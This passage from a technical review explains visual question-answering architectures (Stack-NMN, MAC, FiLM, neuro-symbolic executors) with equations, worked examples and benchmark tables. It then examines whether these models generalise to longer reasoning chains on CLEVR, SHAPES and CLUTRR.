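$$u = W_2\big[W_1^{(t)} q + b_1;\; c_{t-1}\big] + b_2, \qquad w^{(t)} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{MLP}(u))$$

The semicolon joins two vectors end to end, and MLP is a small fully connected network. The controller also uses *u* to attend to the question's words, which produces the next text vector. There are nine modules, including a `NoOp` that does nothing and fills the steps a short question does not need.

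With soft weights there is no tree to show which module's output goes where. Stack-NMN keeps intermediate attention maps on a stack instead, a memory in which the last item stored is the first one out. The stack consists of slots *A*₁ to *A*_L and a pointer *p*, a list of weights that is 1 at the top slot and 0 elsewhere. To push a map *z*, a module moves the pointer up one slot and writes:

$$p \leftarrow \mathrm{shift}_{+1}(p), \qquad A_i \leftarrow A_i\,(1 - p_i) + z\,p_i$$

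To pop, it reads the top slot and moves the pointer down:

$$z = \sum_i A_i\, p_i, \qquad p \leftarrow \mathrm{shift}_{-1}(p)$$

`Find` pushes one map. `Transform`, which shifts attention, pops one and pushes one. `And` pops two and pushes one, and `Compare` pops two and produces an answer. Each module works on its own copy of the stack, and the system then averages the copies:

$$A^{(t+1)} = \sum_m w_m^{(t)} A_m^{(t)}, \qquad p^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_m w_m^{(t)} p_m^{(t)}\Big)$$

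The final answer is the sum, over all steps, of the scores from the two answering modules multiplied by their weights.

Suppose slot 1 holds a map *C* of the circles, slot 2 is empty, and the controller gives `Find` a weight of 0.9 and `Transform` 0.1. In `Find`'s copy, a new map *R* of the red things goes into slot 2 and *C* stays the same. In `Transform`'s copy, a shifted map *T* replaces *C* in slot 1 and slot 2 stays empty. The weighted average has 0.9*C* + 0.1*T* in slot 1, 0.9*R* in slot 2, and a pointer of (0.1, 0.9). Slot 1 now includes a faint shifted copy of the circles that a discrete program running `Find` would not have added, and later modules have to use this mixed map.

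The softmax is meant to push the pointer back towards a single slot. The formula as printed would instead spread it out, since a softmax of 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.31 and 0.69. A working version presumably multiplies the values by a large constant first. With a factor of ten, the top slot in this example gets more than 0.999.

Without expert layouts, Stack-NMN scored 93.0% on CLEVR and Hu and colleagues' 2017 system scored 69.0%, while Johnson and colleagues' system did not converge. Expert layouts raised Stack-NMN's score by 3.5 points, to 96.5%, and the 2017 system's by almost 15 points. On VQA, which uses photographs, Stack-NMN scored 65.5% without expert layouts and 66.0% with them, and the 2017 system scored 64.9%.

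The controller still learned to choose modules almost discretely. On average it put over 98% of the weight on one module when trained without layouts, and over 99.99% when trained with them. Hu and colleagues tested whether the remaining weight mattered by keeping only the top module at each step at test time. Accuracy fell by less than four points, to 90.0% without layout training and 94.8% with it. They take this as a sign that the system works like an ordinary module network, and for most questions it evidently does. But the version trained with layouts lost almost two points even though it put less than 0.01% of the weight on other modules on average, so these small weights seem to affect some answers.

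Stack-NMN also limits chain length. Each step uses its own learned matrix *W*₁, so the number of steps is fixed during training. If a question needs more modules than there are steps, the controller cannot run the extra ones.

### Keeping the planner and rebuilding the execution engine

Other groups kept the programs and tried to improve the rest of the system. *Transparency by Design* (Mascharka, Tran and colleagues, 2018) reuses Johnson and colleagues' program generator unchanged but replaces the generic modules with ones designed for each job. Modules that locate things pass on a single attention map, as in the first module networks, and most modules also receive the image features, so that visual information is not lost in a long program. Each cell's weight comes from its own sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the weights again do not have to add up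 to one.

Mascharka and colleagues designed the `Relate` module to carry information across the whole picture, so that it can mark, for example, everything to the right of a sphere. An ordinary 3-by-3 convolution reaches only one cell in each direction, so they chain five, with the cells each one samples spaced 1, 2, 4, 8 and 1 apart. Together the five reach 16 cells in each direction, enough to cross a 14-by-14 grid.

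Trained on ground-truth programs, this system scored 98.7% on CLEVR. Looking at the attention maps then led Mascharka and colleagues to its remaining mistakes. Where objects stood close together, the grid was too coarse to separate them, and in one example the system took a cylinder for a sphere. Moving to a 28-by-28 grid, along with a small penalty on stray attention, brought accuracy to 99.1%. Since the program generator was the same one Johnson and colleagues had used, most of the errors in their 96.9% system must have come from the modules and the image features. (Mascharka and colleagues list End-to-End Module Networks at 88.8% overall, and some later papers repeat this. It appears to be that system's average on attribute comparisons, copied into the wrong column. Its overall score is 83.7%.)

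Yi and colleagues went further and removed learning from the execution engine. In their system, a scene parser network finds the objects in an image and lists each one's shape, size, colour, material and position. A question parser writes a program in CLEVR's functions, which runs on the list of objects as plain Python code. For example, `count` counts the items in a list and `filter_color` keeps those of a given colour. If a function cannot take the previous one's output, the system picks a random answer.

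A hand-written executor changes what the planner can learn from a reward. When the modules are themselves half-trained, a correct program may still earn nothing. With exact functions and a good object list, a correct program earns the reward practically every time. Yi and colleagues pretrained the question parser on a few ground-truth programs and then used REINFORCE on questions and answers:

| Ground-truth programs | Per question family | CLEVR accuracy |
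|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1 | 74.4% |
| 180 | 2 | 89.5% |
| 270 | 3 | 99.8% |

So the hand-written system did better with 270 programs than Johnson and colleagues' system did with 700,000. The comparison slightly favors the hand-written system, because its scene parser learned from 4,000 rendered images labeled with every object's outline and attributes, which Johnson and colleagues did not use.

An exact executor can still give wrong answers if the object list is wrong. When the colour palettes for cubes and cylinders were swapped, the system's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 63.9%. Yi and colleagues traced the failure to the scene parser, which had learned to tell shapes apart by their colours. A version that judged shape from a greyscale image scored 98.4% on the swapped palettes, with the same question parser and executor.

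### Exact layouts and soft ones

In a discrete layout, each module runs once on the inputs the program assigns to it, and a person can read the program or replace it with a better one. Good programs are hard to find, however. CLEVR's program vocabulary has about 40 symbols, so there are around 10¹⁶ possible sequences of ten symbols, nearly all of them useless. The reward is also a weak signal, since a wrong program still gets half of the yes/no questions right, so these systems needed example programs, sometimes in large numbers. A soft layout avoids the search by giving every module a weight that backpropagation can adjust, but it computes a blend that may not match any single program.

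In End-to-End Module Networks the layout is discrete, but each module receives a soft mixture of the question's words. Hu and colleagues show a `find` module that should have located a metallic red thing but also attended to the word *right*, which belonged to a later step. They suggest that it used the word to concentrate on the left half of the image. This helps with the question at hand, but the module is no longer simply finding metallic red things, and its output might be wrong in a layout where the next step goes in another direction.

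Hu and colleagues' system scored 96.19% on SHAPES without any expert layouts. But Vedantam and colleagues argue that its programs no longer explained its answers, since information could leak from the question to the answer through the word attention. Their own system lets the question affect the answer only through the program.

The table lists what each system needed and how it scored. Some scores are from CLEVR's validation set and others from its test set, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

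| System | Layout | Ground-truth programs | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-End Module Networks | discrete | none | 69.0% |
| End-to-End Module Networks | discrete | all | 83.7% |
| Johnson and colleagues | discrete | 9,000 | 88.6% |
| Johnson and colleagues | discrete | 18,000 | 95.4% |
| Johnson and colleagues | discrete | all | 96.9% |
| Vedantam and colleagues | discrete | 1,000 with their questions, the rest without | 97.7% |
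| Stack-NMN | soft | none | 93.0% |
| Stack-NMN | soft | all | 96.5% |
| Transparency by Design | discrete | all | 99.1% |
| Yi and colleagues | discrete, hand-written executor | 270 | 99.8% |

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (Mao, Gan and colleagues, 2019) shows that a system can learn discrete layouts without any example programs. Its planner writes a discrete program and learns by REINFORCE, as in Yi and colleagues' system. Its hand-written executor differs in representing a set of objects as a list of probabilities, one per object, so the error in an answer can flow back and teach the system what *red* or *cube* looks like. Training starts with short questions about scenes of at most three objects, then moves on to relations such as "right of", and finally to complex questions. A short question has few plausible programs, so a planner that guesses will sometimes find the right one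 and earn a reward. By the time long questions arrive, it has already learned the parts of their programs. Mao and colleagues found this ordering essential.

The system scored 98.9% on CLEVR and recovered more than 99.9% of the underlying programs. With a tenth of the training images, it still reached 98.9%, while the Transparency by Design network fell to 54.2%.

Training without programs still required other human input. Mao and colleagues trained the object detector beforehand on 4,000 images with a box drawn around every object, and they wrote the list of operations and the code for each one by hand. Their planner learned to arrange these operations for each question but could not add new ones. Johnson and colleagues' generic modules require less handwritten design, only the list of functions and the two module designs, but their system can also only arrange functions that someone chose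 in advance.

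## How does the MAC network replace separate modules with one repeated cell?

The module networks that did best on CLEVR in 2017 needed people to supply a list of modules and a stock of correct programs. Hudson and Manning argued in 2018 that a fixed collection of specialised modules, wired into a rigid tree, makes a system less robust and less able to generalise. They objected that such a system also depends on whatever provides its layouts, which may be a brittle parser, expert demonstrations or the dataset's own programs. They also objected to the training, because discrete layouts need reinforcement learning on top of the example programs.

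The MAC (memory, attention and composition) network replaces the list of modules with one cell that runs a fixed number of times, twelve by default, with mostly the same weights each time. A vector determines what the cell does at each step. Because that vector can vary continuously, backpropagation can train the whole network from questions and answers alone. Stack-NMN, which Hu and colleagues released a few months later, solves the training problem in a similar way but keeps a fixed inventory of modules. Its layout controller is much like the control unit of the MAC cell.

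Hudson and Manning show that a network without modules learns CLEVR better than the module networks of the time, but the two kinds of network differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not test their claim about rigidity on its own.

### The two states and the control unit

A bidirectional LSTM processes the question and produces a contextual vector *cw* for each word and one vector *q* for the whole question. A pretrained convolutional network and two further layers turn the image into a 14-by-14 grid of vectors *k*. The cell updates two 512-dimensional vectors at each step. The control state *c* represents the current operation, and the memory state *m* holds the result so far.

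The control unit begins by transforming the question vector with a matrix that belongs to step *i* alone:

$$q_i = U_i\,q + b_i$$

In *On transfer learning using a MAC model variant*, Marois, Jayram and colleagues (2018) write out the rest of the unit as follows. Square brackets join two vectors end to end, ⊙ multiplies them number by number, and each *W* and *b* is learned.

$$cq_i = W_{cq}[c_{i-1};\,q_i] + b_{cq}$$

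$$ca_{is} = W_{ca}(cq_i \odot cw_s) + b_{ca}, \qquad cv_{is} = \mathrm{softmax}_s(ca_{is}), \qquad c_i = \sum_s cv_{is}\,cw_s$$

The first line combines the previous operation with the question as represented at step *i*. The second uses the result to apply soft attention to the words *s*. Each operation is therefore always a mixture of the question's own words, which Hudson and Manning consider a useful restriction on what the cell can do.

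These equations don't involve the image, so the question alone determines the whole sequence of operations. The control unit therefore acts as a planner, and its sequence of word mixtures is a kind of soft layout. Kim and Lee (2019), in *Learning Dynamics of Attention*, point out that the official code leaves out the previous control state, so in that code each operation depends only on the question and the step number.

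Because of the matrices *U*, the repeated cell also does not share all its weights across steps. Marois and colleagues count about 1.84 million weights in the parts that all steps share. Each step's own transformation of the question adds about 0.52 million, or 6.3 million for twelve steps. As in Stack-NMN, these matrices fix the number of steps during training.

### The read and write units

The read unit decides where in the image to look. For the grid cell at row *h* and column *w*, it computes:

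$$I_{ihw} = (W_m m_{i-1} + b_m) \odot (W_k k_{hw} + b_k)$$

$$I'_{ihw} = W_{I'}[I_{ihw};\,k_{hw}] + b_{I'}$$

$$ra_{ihw} = W_{ra}(c_i \odot I'_{ihw}) + b_{ra}, \qquad rv_{ihw} = \mathrm{softmax}_{hw}(ra_{ihw}), \qquad r_i = \sum_{h,w} rv_{ihw}\,k_{hw}$$

The first equation measures how each part of the image relates to the previous result, which matters for phrases like "in front of the block". The second adds the image vector back in because some steps need facts unrelated to the previous result, as when a question asks for the total of two separate groups. The last line applies soft attention over the image, guided by the control state, and outputs the weighted average *r*.

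The write unit merges that average with the old memory:

$$m_i^{info} = W[r_i;\,m_{i-1}] + b$$

In the basic cell this is the new memory. Hudson and Manning add two optional parts. Self-attention lets a step draw on all earlier memories, weighted by how similar their operations were to the current one:

$$sa_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\big(W(c_i \odot c_j) + b\big), \qquad m_i^{sa} = \sum_{j<i} sa_{ij}\,m_j, \qquad m'_i = W_s m_i^{sa} + W_p m_i^{info} + b$$

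This is how a chain of cells can imitate a branching program, since a comparison at step 6 can retrieve a result from step 2. The second part, the memory gate, lets the network skip a step:

$$c'_i = W c_i + b, \qquad m_i = \sigma(c'_i)\,m_{i-1} + \big(1 - \sigma(c'_i)\big)\,m'_i$$

Here σ is the sigmoid. If its value is close to 1, the old memory passes through almost unchanged. (Hudson and Manning describe a gate bias of −1 as the setting that favours the old memory, which is the reverse of the printed equation, so their code presumably swaps the two terms.)

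After the last step, a small classifier uses the final memory and the question vector to choose among CLEVR's 28 answers. Until then, the question influences the memory only through attention weights and the gate. Hudson and Manning deliberately keep the question and memory separate, and credit this separation with much of the network's ability to generalise.

### A three-step question

Hudson and Manning show a three-cell network answering a question about a purple cylinder. The question identifies the cylinder by its position relative to a sphere instead of naming it, and identifies the sphere as the one in front of a tiny blue block.

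In the first step, the control unit puts most of its weight on "tiny", "blue" and "block". The starting memory is the same for every question, so only these words guide the read unit. The read unit attends to the block, and the first memory holds the block's features, including some information about its location.

In the second step, the control state represents "the sphere in front". Suppose the picture also contains a grey sphere behind the block, and that trained weights give an object 3 points for being a sphere and 3 for being in front of whatever is in memory. These numbers, and the grey sphere, are invented:

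| Object | Sphere | In front of the block | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cyan sphere | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.907 |
| grey sphere | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.045 |
| purple cylinder | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.045 |
| blue block | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |

The position points come from the product of memory and image in the first read equation, and the shape points come from the image vector in the second. Without the memory, the two spheres would tie. The result that goes into the second memory is mostly the cyan sphere, with small traces of the other objects.

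The third step repeats the process from the cyan sphere and reaches the purple cylinder. The classifier combines the cylinder's features with the question, which asks for a colour, and answers "purple". Hudson and Manning also see the attention work backwards from the end of the question in other examples.

CLEVR's program for a question of this form has about eleven functions, and the network used three MAC cells. One attention map can replace several filters, because "tiny", "blue" and "block" can all raise the score of the same image location.

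### Results on CLEVR, and a comparison with FiLM

With twelve cells and no programs, MAC answered 98.9% of CLEVR's test questions correctly. The best earlier result without programs, 97.7%, belonged to a very different design. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017), in *FiLM*, use an ordinary convolutional network with no attention, no memory and no layout, and let the question adjust it from outside. FiLM is short for feature-wise linear modulation. A recurrent network reads the question and predicts two numbers, γ and β, for each feature map *F* in each block of layers. The network then rescales and shifts the whole map:

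$$\mathrm{FiLM}(F) = \gamma F + \beta$$

If one map responds to red things and another to metal things, the model can answer a question about red things by increasing γ for the first map and setting it to zero for the second. Each map's γ applies to every position in the image. Hudson and Manning criticise this because the question cannot select a region directly. Perez and colleagues found that it does so indirectly, since regions with the relevant features end up with the largest values.

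| Question type | Johnson and colleagues, all programs | FiLM | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.9% | 97.7% | 98.9% |
| Counting | 92.7% | 94.3% | 97.1% |
| Existence | 97.1% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Comparing numbers | 98.7% | 96.8% | 99.1% |
| Naming an attribute | 98.1% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Comparing attributes | 98.9% | 99.1% | 99.5% |

MAC made about half as many errors as FiLM and led in every category. It also led on CLEVR-Humans, a smaller set of questions written by people. Counting was its weakest category. The read unit's softmax loses the totals that the first module networks kept for counting. Most of MAC's errors were counts off by one or wrong answers to questions about heavily hidden objects. Its counts tended to be slightly low when objects were partly hidden, so Hudson and Manning suspected that the network adds up a continuous quantity instead of counting whole objects.

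Other groups have reproduced the result, though not all scored as high. Kim and Lee's version reached 99.0%, and Marois and colleagues got 96.17% after training for 20 epochs (passes through the data) on 90% of the training set.

The difference between MAC and the other models was much larger when data was scarce. Hudson and Manning trained it on random subsets of CLEVR alongside FiLM, Johnson and colleagues' program-trained system and stacked attention:

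| Share of training questions | MAC | The other three models |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97.6% | 70–93% |
| 25% | 94.3% | 50–77% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 49.0–54.9% |

With a tenth of the data, the other models scored not far above the 42.1% that guessing from the question type achieves. The cell with self-attention and the memory gate scored 85.5%, and the basic cell scored 84.5%. MAC also learned faster, needing six epochs, or 9.5 hours, to pass the accuracy that FiLM reached in about 80 epochs and four days.

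The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner later did even better with a tenth of the images, but it used a hand-written executor and a pretrained object detector.

Like CLEVR's standard test, these experiments measure neither longer chains nor new combinations of steps. Marois and colleagues did test new pairings of shape and colour, using the swapped palettes for cubes and cylinders. Accuracy fell from 96.9% on the training palettes to 79.5% after a swap, roughly the same drop as for FiLM and two module networks. In one failure, a question asked for the shape of a grey cylinder. The network's attention found the right object but the network misidentified it as a cube, because training had included grey cubes but no grey cylinders. After further training on 30,000 questions with the new palettes, accuracy on those palettes rose to 95.6%.

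### Removing parts of the cell

Hudson and Manning retrained the network with parts missing or changed, on all of CLEVR and on a tenth of it. These are some of the validation accuracies:

| Version | All data | 10% of data |
|---|---|---|
| Basic MAC cell | 98.9% | 84.5% |
| No control state | 55.6% | 51.5% |
| Whole question as the control state | 80.7% | 65.0% |
| Control state not tied to the question's words | 95.3% | 63.2% |
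| One state for both control and memory | 93.9% | 64.7% |
| Separate weights for each step | 97.8% | 67.5% |
| No direct image vector in the read unit | 98.4% | 73.4% |
| Final answer without the question | 97.8% | 64.7% |
| New memory = what the step just read | 98.2% | 84.5% |
| Self-attention and memory gate added | 99.5% | 85.5% |

Without a control state, the network does about as well as a model that merges one summary of the image with one of the question (52.3%). Accuracy drops by 18 points when the cell receives the entire question at every step and must select the relevant part of a long sentence. This result suggests that breaking the question into pieces matters more than any other part of the design.

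The row with separate weights directly tests Hudson and Manning's central idea. Giving each step its own cell lowers accuracy by only a point when data is plentiful, but by 17 points with a tenth of the data. A shared cell has 1.84 million weights and learns from all twelve steps of every question, while twelve separate cells have about 22 million weights in total. The result supports sharing one cell across steps, but it is weaker evidence against module networks, because a module is also shared across every question that uses it.

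The most surprising row is the one in which each step overwrites the memory with what it has just read. The classifier then receives the question and a single weighted average of the image grid. The first eleven steps can affect the answer only by changing which parts of the image the twelfth reads. Yet accuracy falls by less than a point with all the data and not at all with a tenth of it. Many CLEVR questions compare two groups of objects, and a program would store one count while working out the other. This version of MAC cannot store the first count, so its last read of the image must cover both groups. Marois and colleagues made the same simplification, along with several others, and lost about one point compared with their own full MAC (95.3% versus 96.2%).

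### How many of the twelve steps does it use?

Hudson and Manning found that accuracy rose with the number of cells, with significant gains up to eight. Earlier models that repeated attention had usually stopped improving after two or three rounds, so Hudson and Manning took the gains as a sign that MAC actually uses its steps. The gains were small, though. *Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language* (2023), which uses MAC, gives Hudson and Manning's accuracy with four cells as 97.9%, one point below their accuracy with twelve.

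Kim and Lee trained networks with between 2 and 30 cells, five times for each length. They compared the ordinary MAC with a version of their own called DAFT MAC (for *dynamics of attention for focus transition*). In the ordinary network, attention can jump anywhere in the question from one step to the next. In DAFT MAC, the word scores *a* change smoothly over time, at a rate set by a learned function *f*:

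$$a_{t_1} = a_{t_0} + \int_{t_0}^{t_1} f(a_t, t)\,dt$$

A numerical solver computes the integral, and the scores start at zero, so attention is initially spread evenly over all the words. With four cells, DAFT MAC reached 98.9%, the accuracy that Hudson and Manning had reported for MAC with twelve. Neither DAFT MAC nor ordinary MAC improved beyond eight cells, and Kim and Lee conclude that four steps are enough for CLEVR. Smooth attention explains only a small part of why four cells did so well, because their ordinary MAC already scored 98.6% with four.

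They also measured how far the attention over the words moves in total by adding up the distances between each step's weights and the next step's. The distance is 0 for identical weights and 1 for weights with no words in common, so the maximum for four cells is 3. The ordinary MAC averaged 2.06 and DAFT MAC 1.62. With more cells, the total kept growing for MAC but barely changed for DAFT MAC, although accuracy was the same. Much of the movement in a long MAC network is therefore unnecessary for the answer. The order in which MAC visited the words also varied between training runs, while DAFT MAC's order stayed much the same.

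Eyzaguirre and Soto (2020), in *Differentiable Adaptive Computation Time for Visual Reasoning*, let the network learn when to stop. In their method, DACT, every step *n* produces its own provisional answer *y* (a probability for each possible answer) and a number *h* between 0 and 1 that represents its uncertainty. The method multiplies the uncertainties together and uses the product to blend each new answer with the earlier ones:

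$$p_n = h_n\,p_{n-1}, \qquad a_n = p_{n-1}\,y_n + (1 - p_{n-1})\,a_{n-1}, \qquad p_0 = 1$$

Once *p* is near zero, later steps can hardly change the accumulated answer *a*. Training adds a penalty proportional to the sum of all the *p* values, which rewards the network for becoming certain early. All the steps run during training, so the method stays differentiable. At test time, the network stops as soon as the second-placed answer can no longer catch up with the leader. With *d* steps left, the condition is:

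$$\Pr(\text{leader})\,(1 - p_n)^d \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{runner-up}) + p_n d$$

Suppose nine steps remain, the leading answer has probability 0.9 and the runner-up 0.05. If *p* is 0.01, the left side is 0.82 and the right side is 0.14, so the network stops. If *p* is 0.1, the left side is 0.35 and the right side is 0.95, so it continues.

DACT networks used more steps for question families with longer descriptions and fewer for simple ones, though the training data had no difficulty labels. They were more accurate than ordinary MAC networks with a similar average number of steps. Very few questions needed all twelve steps. Eyzaguirre and Soto examined the attention of the ordinary twelve-step network and found that most steps repeated earlier ones or were padding, such as attending to punctuation. In their printed example, only three of the twelve steps were useful. Extra cells could also lower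 accuracy, since a fifteen-step MAC with a memory gate did worse than a twelve-step one. DACT with a limit of fifteen steps gave their best result, 98.72%, compared with 98.6% for their best ordinary MAC.

The number of cells sets an upper limit on how many steps the MAC network can take, and on CLEVR it usually takes far fewer. Each cell can also cover several of the dataset's functions and attend to two objects at once, so cells do not correspond to program steps in any fixed way. By comparison, FiLM has layers but no reasoning steps as such, and it scored 93.5% with one block, 97.1% with two, and 96.9% with twelve. A four-block version in which the question adjusted only the first block still reached 97.3%. If a network can do this well when the question adjusts only one block, high accuracy on CLEVR is poor evidence that a model has carried out a long chain of operations.

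The twelve steps are also hard for people to follow. Hu and colleagues showed human raters each step's attention over the words and the image and asked them to rate the clarity of the reasoning from 1 to 4. MAC averaged 2.46, while Stack-NMN averaged 3.33 without expert layouts and 3.47 with them. Some of the difference may come from length, since MAC always ran twelve steps and Stack-NMN usually ran fewer. The raters also predicted whether the network's answer was right. They were correct 56.5% of the time for MAC, which is not reliably better than guessing. For Stack-NMN, they were correct 62.5% of the time without expert layouts but only 54.5% with them, so even a trace that looks clear may do little to help people spot mistakes.

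### Photographs and human movement

CLEVR's pictures contain three kinds of shape, while *GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) presents a dataset of the same general kind built from about 113,000 real photographs. Software generated 22 million questions from descriptions of each photograph's objects and their relations, and a balanced subset of 1.7 million makes guessing harder. Each question has a program. The program for "What color is the apple on the white table?" selects the table, checks that it is white, finds the apple on it, and names the colour. Most questions take two or three steps.

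MAC with four cells scored 54.06%, compared with 49.74% for the attention model that had won the 2017 VQA challenge, 41.07% for an LSTM that never received the image, and 89.3% for people. MAC's accuracy fell as the number of operations in the program rose, but most of the chains were short, and its overall accuracy was still far below that of people.

The number of steps was probably not what held it back. In the GQA paper, Hudson and Manning report that networks with more cells did better, and take this as evidence that the questions are compositional. Later experiments disagree. Kim and Lee found that two steps were roughly enough. Eyzaguirre and Soto got between 77.4% and 77.5% with two, three, four and five steps, and found that even two steps were only marginally better than one. (Their scores are too far above 54.06% for the two sets of results to be comparable, but they can be compared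 with one another.)

Misunderstanding the question explains only part of the gap between MAC and people on GQA. When Hudson and Manning gave MAC each question's program instead of the sentence, accuracy rose from 53.8% to 59.7%, still 30 points below people. Better image descriptions also helped, and the best results came from giving the network the exact list of objects and relations. GQA has 1,878 possible answers, compared with 28 in CLEVR, and much of the difficulty seems to lie in recognising what is in the photograph.

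A more recent study tests the control unit itself. Li, Sugandhika and colleagues (2025), in *IMoRe*, argue that a soft mixture of question words is an ambiguous instruction, and replace it with the functions of a program. Their network still has a memory that it updates at each step, much like MAC's, and no specialised modules. The task is to answer questions about recordings of human movement, such as what a person does before moving left. All four systems in this comparison use the same pretrained motion encoder:

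| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hand-designed modules | 44.0% |
| MAC | 58.2% |
| Memory cell guided by program functions | 60.7% |
| The same, with a choice of feature levels | 64.0% |

The modules do much better with the encoder they were designed for (57.8%), so the 14-point gap between them and MAC is weak evidence about modules in general. Programs have only a small advantage over MAC's word mixtures, about ten of the 393 test questions.

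The clearer difference appeared when a trained predictor wrote the programs and some of them were wrong. The hand-designed modules, with their own encoder, fell from 57.8% to 47.2%, and the two versions of the guided cell lost 0.7 and 2.5 points. In Li and colleagues' explanation, a wrong function in an explicit program corrupts every later result, while a cell that treats the program as guidance can still draw on the rest of its input. Their cell also receives the question separately, unlike a strict program executor.

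## Do these models handle longer chains than they were trained on?

For a longer question, a module network's planner has to write a longer program, and its modules have to pass their results through more stages. MAC doesn't write a program, but it runs for a fixed number of steps. A single accuracy score on long questions can't show which part failed, so the most useful experiments change one part and keep the others the same.

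### One extra module on SHAPES

In the earliest and most encouraging test, Andreas and colleagues trained their module network on SHAPES questions that need four or five modules, then tested it on questions that need six. It scored 89.7%, compared with 85.2% when its training included six-module questions and 61.7% for always giving the more common answer. They concluded that the model can handle questions more complicated than any it has seen.

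This is weak evidence, partly because it tests only the modules. The parser and hand-written rules that plan the layout produce a six-module layout in the same way as a five-module one. The extra length is also small. Adding a second `re-attend` to the five-module layout for "Is there a red shape above a circle?" makes six, and the network then has to move attention twice instead of once.

All the answers are yes or no, so correct guesses can hide failures. If the network lost track on a fifth of the pictures and guessed, but got the rest right, it would still score about 90%.

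The biggest problem is the small number of questions. Each is paired with 64 images, so the 1,024 pairs in the 2016 test set cover only 16 of the dataset's 244 questions. The published scores fit a set in which five of those questions need four modules, nine need five and two need six. The held-out test would then have only two questions, and the difference between 85.2% and 89.7% would be about six images. With the same split, the scores of the network trained without six-module questions (97.7%, 91.1% and 89.7% for four, five and six modules) average 93.0%, but the paper reports 90.8% overall, so at least one of these four numbers is probably wrong.

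### Short and long questions in CLEVR

Johnson and colleagues tried a much larger step, training their program generator and modules on CLEVR's short questions and testing them on the long ones. The generator learned from ground-truth programs for short questions only (18,000 according to the paper's text, 25,000 according to its results table). In a second stage, they continued training on short and long questions together, without any more programs. For the module network, this stage changed only the program generator and left the modules as they were.

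| Model | Short, after stage 1 | Long, after stage 1 | Short, after stage 2 | Long, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM without the image | 46.4% | 48.6% | 46.5% | 49.9% |
| Image and question summaries, no attention | 54.0% | 52.8% | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Attention, no layout | 74.2% | 64.3% | 74.2% | 67.8% |
| Program generator and modules | 95.9% | 55.3% | 95.6% | 77.8% |

After the first stage, the module network was far ahead of the ordinary attention model on short questions. On long ones it scored 55.3%, nine points behind that model and only about seven points above an LSTM that never receives the image.

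The planner was largely responsible. The 20-step question quoted earlier, one of the paper's examples, compares a count of matte blocks with a count of red rubber spheres to the left of a large red cylinder. The planner wrote a 15-function program that left out the spheres and the step to the left, and compared the blocks with the large red cylinders. In another example, it reduced "large rubber things that are in front of the large rubber sphere" to "large rubber spheres" and wrote 12 functions instead of 16. Both programs are complete and run without errors, so the system answered an easier question in each case.

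Retuning the planner on long questions raised accuracy on such questions from 55.3% to 77.8%. The higher figure tests whether the modules, rather than the whole system, can extrapolate, because only the modules had never been part of a long program during training.

The gap between long and short questions is about 18 points. The module design can't be the cause, because it reached 98–99% on comparisons of two counts, which need long programs, when its training included every length and all the ground-truth programs. Poor object recognition is also an unlikely cause, since the same modules scored 95.6% on short questions about the same kind of picture.

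The remaining errors could still come from the planner. In the second stage it learned only from whether its answers were right, and Johnson and colleagues don't report how many of its long programs were correct afterwards. Some of the 77.8% may also come from wrong programs that happened to give the right answer. The errors could also come from the modules, which had no chance to adapt. A comparison module trained on simple counts might do worse when each count comes from a longer sub-program.

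Running the frozen modules on the correct long programs would separate these explanations. If accuracy rose to about 95%, the planner would account for the rest of the gap. Johnson and colleagues report no such test. Some of the gap may also arise because long questions are harder even for models trained on them. The attention model still did six points worse on long questions than on short ones after training on both.

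### MAC on stories about families

In CLEVR, long questions differ from short ones in structure as well as length. *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset that lets researchers set the chain length directly. It consists of short stories about invented families, and the task is to name a relation that the story doesn't state. In one story, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett, and phones his brother, Boyd, who goes to a baseball game with his son, Jim. The answer, that Brett is Jim's grandfather, depends on three stated relations, so the chain length is three.

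Software builds each story backwards from its answer. It takes a relation from a random family tree, such as Brett being Jim's grandfather, and replaces it with two relations that imply it: Brett is Boyd's father, and Boyd is Jim's father. It can then replace "Brett is Boyd's father" with "Brett is Frank's father" and "Frank is Boyd's brother", and so on until the chain is long enough. Crowd workers wrote 6,016 paraphrases of one, two or three relations at a time, and the software joins these to make longer stories.

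Sinha and colleagues trained models on stories with two or three relations, or with two to four, and tested them on every length up to ten. Each training set had 5,000 stories per length. They also held back a fifth of the paraphrases and a tenth of the combinations of three or more relations, so test stories could differ from the training stories in wording and logic as well as length.

MAC was one of the models Sinha and colleagues tested on CLUTRR. They ran it for six steps, whatever the length of the story. On CLEVR, MAC's control unit takes its operations from the words of the question. A CLUTRR query is just a pair of people, so it doesn't indicate which steps to take, and the network has to find the chain in the story.

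Every model's accuracy fell as the stories grew longer. Sinha and colleagues show this in a graph. Li and Minervini (2022), in *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories Assessing Systematic Generalisation in Neural Models*, list MAC's accuracy for each length on the same datasets. These figures are for the versions with the best validation accuracy, in per cent:

| Relations in the chain | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
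|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC trained on 2–3 | 69 | 67 | 40 | 38 | 30 | 31 | 29 | 35 | 32 |
| MAC trained on 2–4 | 72 | 63 | 39 | 38 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 31 | 32 |

MAC's accuracy drops sharply at four relations and then levels off at around 30%. The limit of six steps can't explain a drop that comes well before six. The problem also doesn't look like a simple failure to extrapolate. Adding four-relation stories to the training set left accuracy on such stories at about 40%, and MAC got about a third of the stories wrong even at the lengths it had trained on.

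Much of the text models' difficulty was in reading. Sinha and colleagues attribute the poor results on the main task to unfamiliar wording. When they used the same small set of paraphrases for training and testing, the text models became competitive with a network that received the relations directly. This control doesn't show that the text models handle long chains well, though, because that network also gets worse as chains grow.

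The stories are also hard for people when time is limited. Crowd workers with a time limit scored 85% on two relations, 48% on four and 41% on six. Another group with unlimited time got every story right, taking about six minutes on each.

### Systems that start from the relation graph

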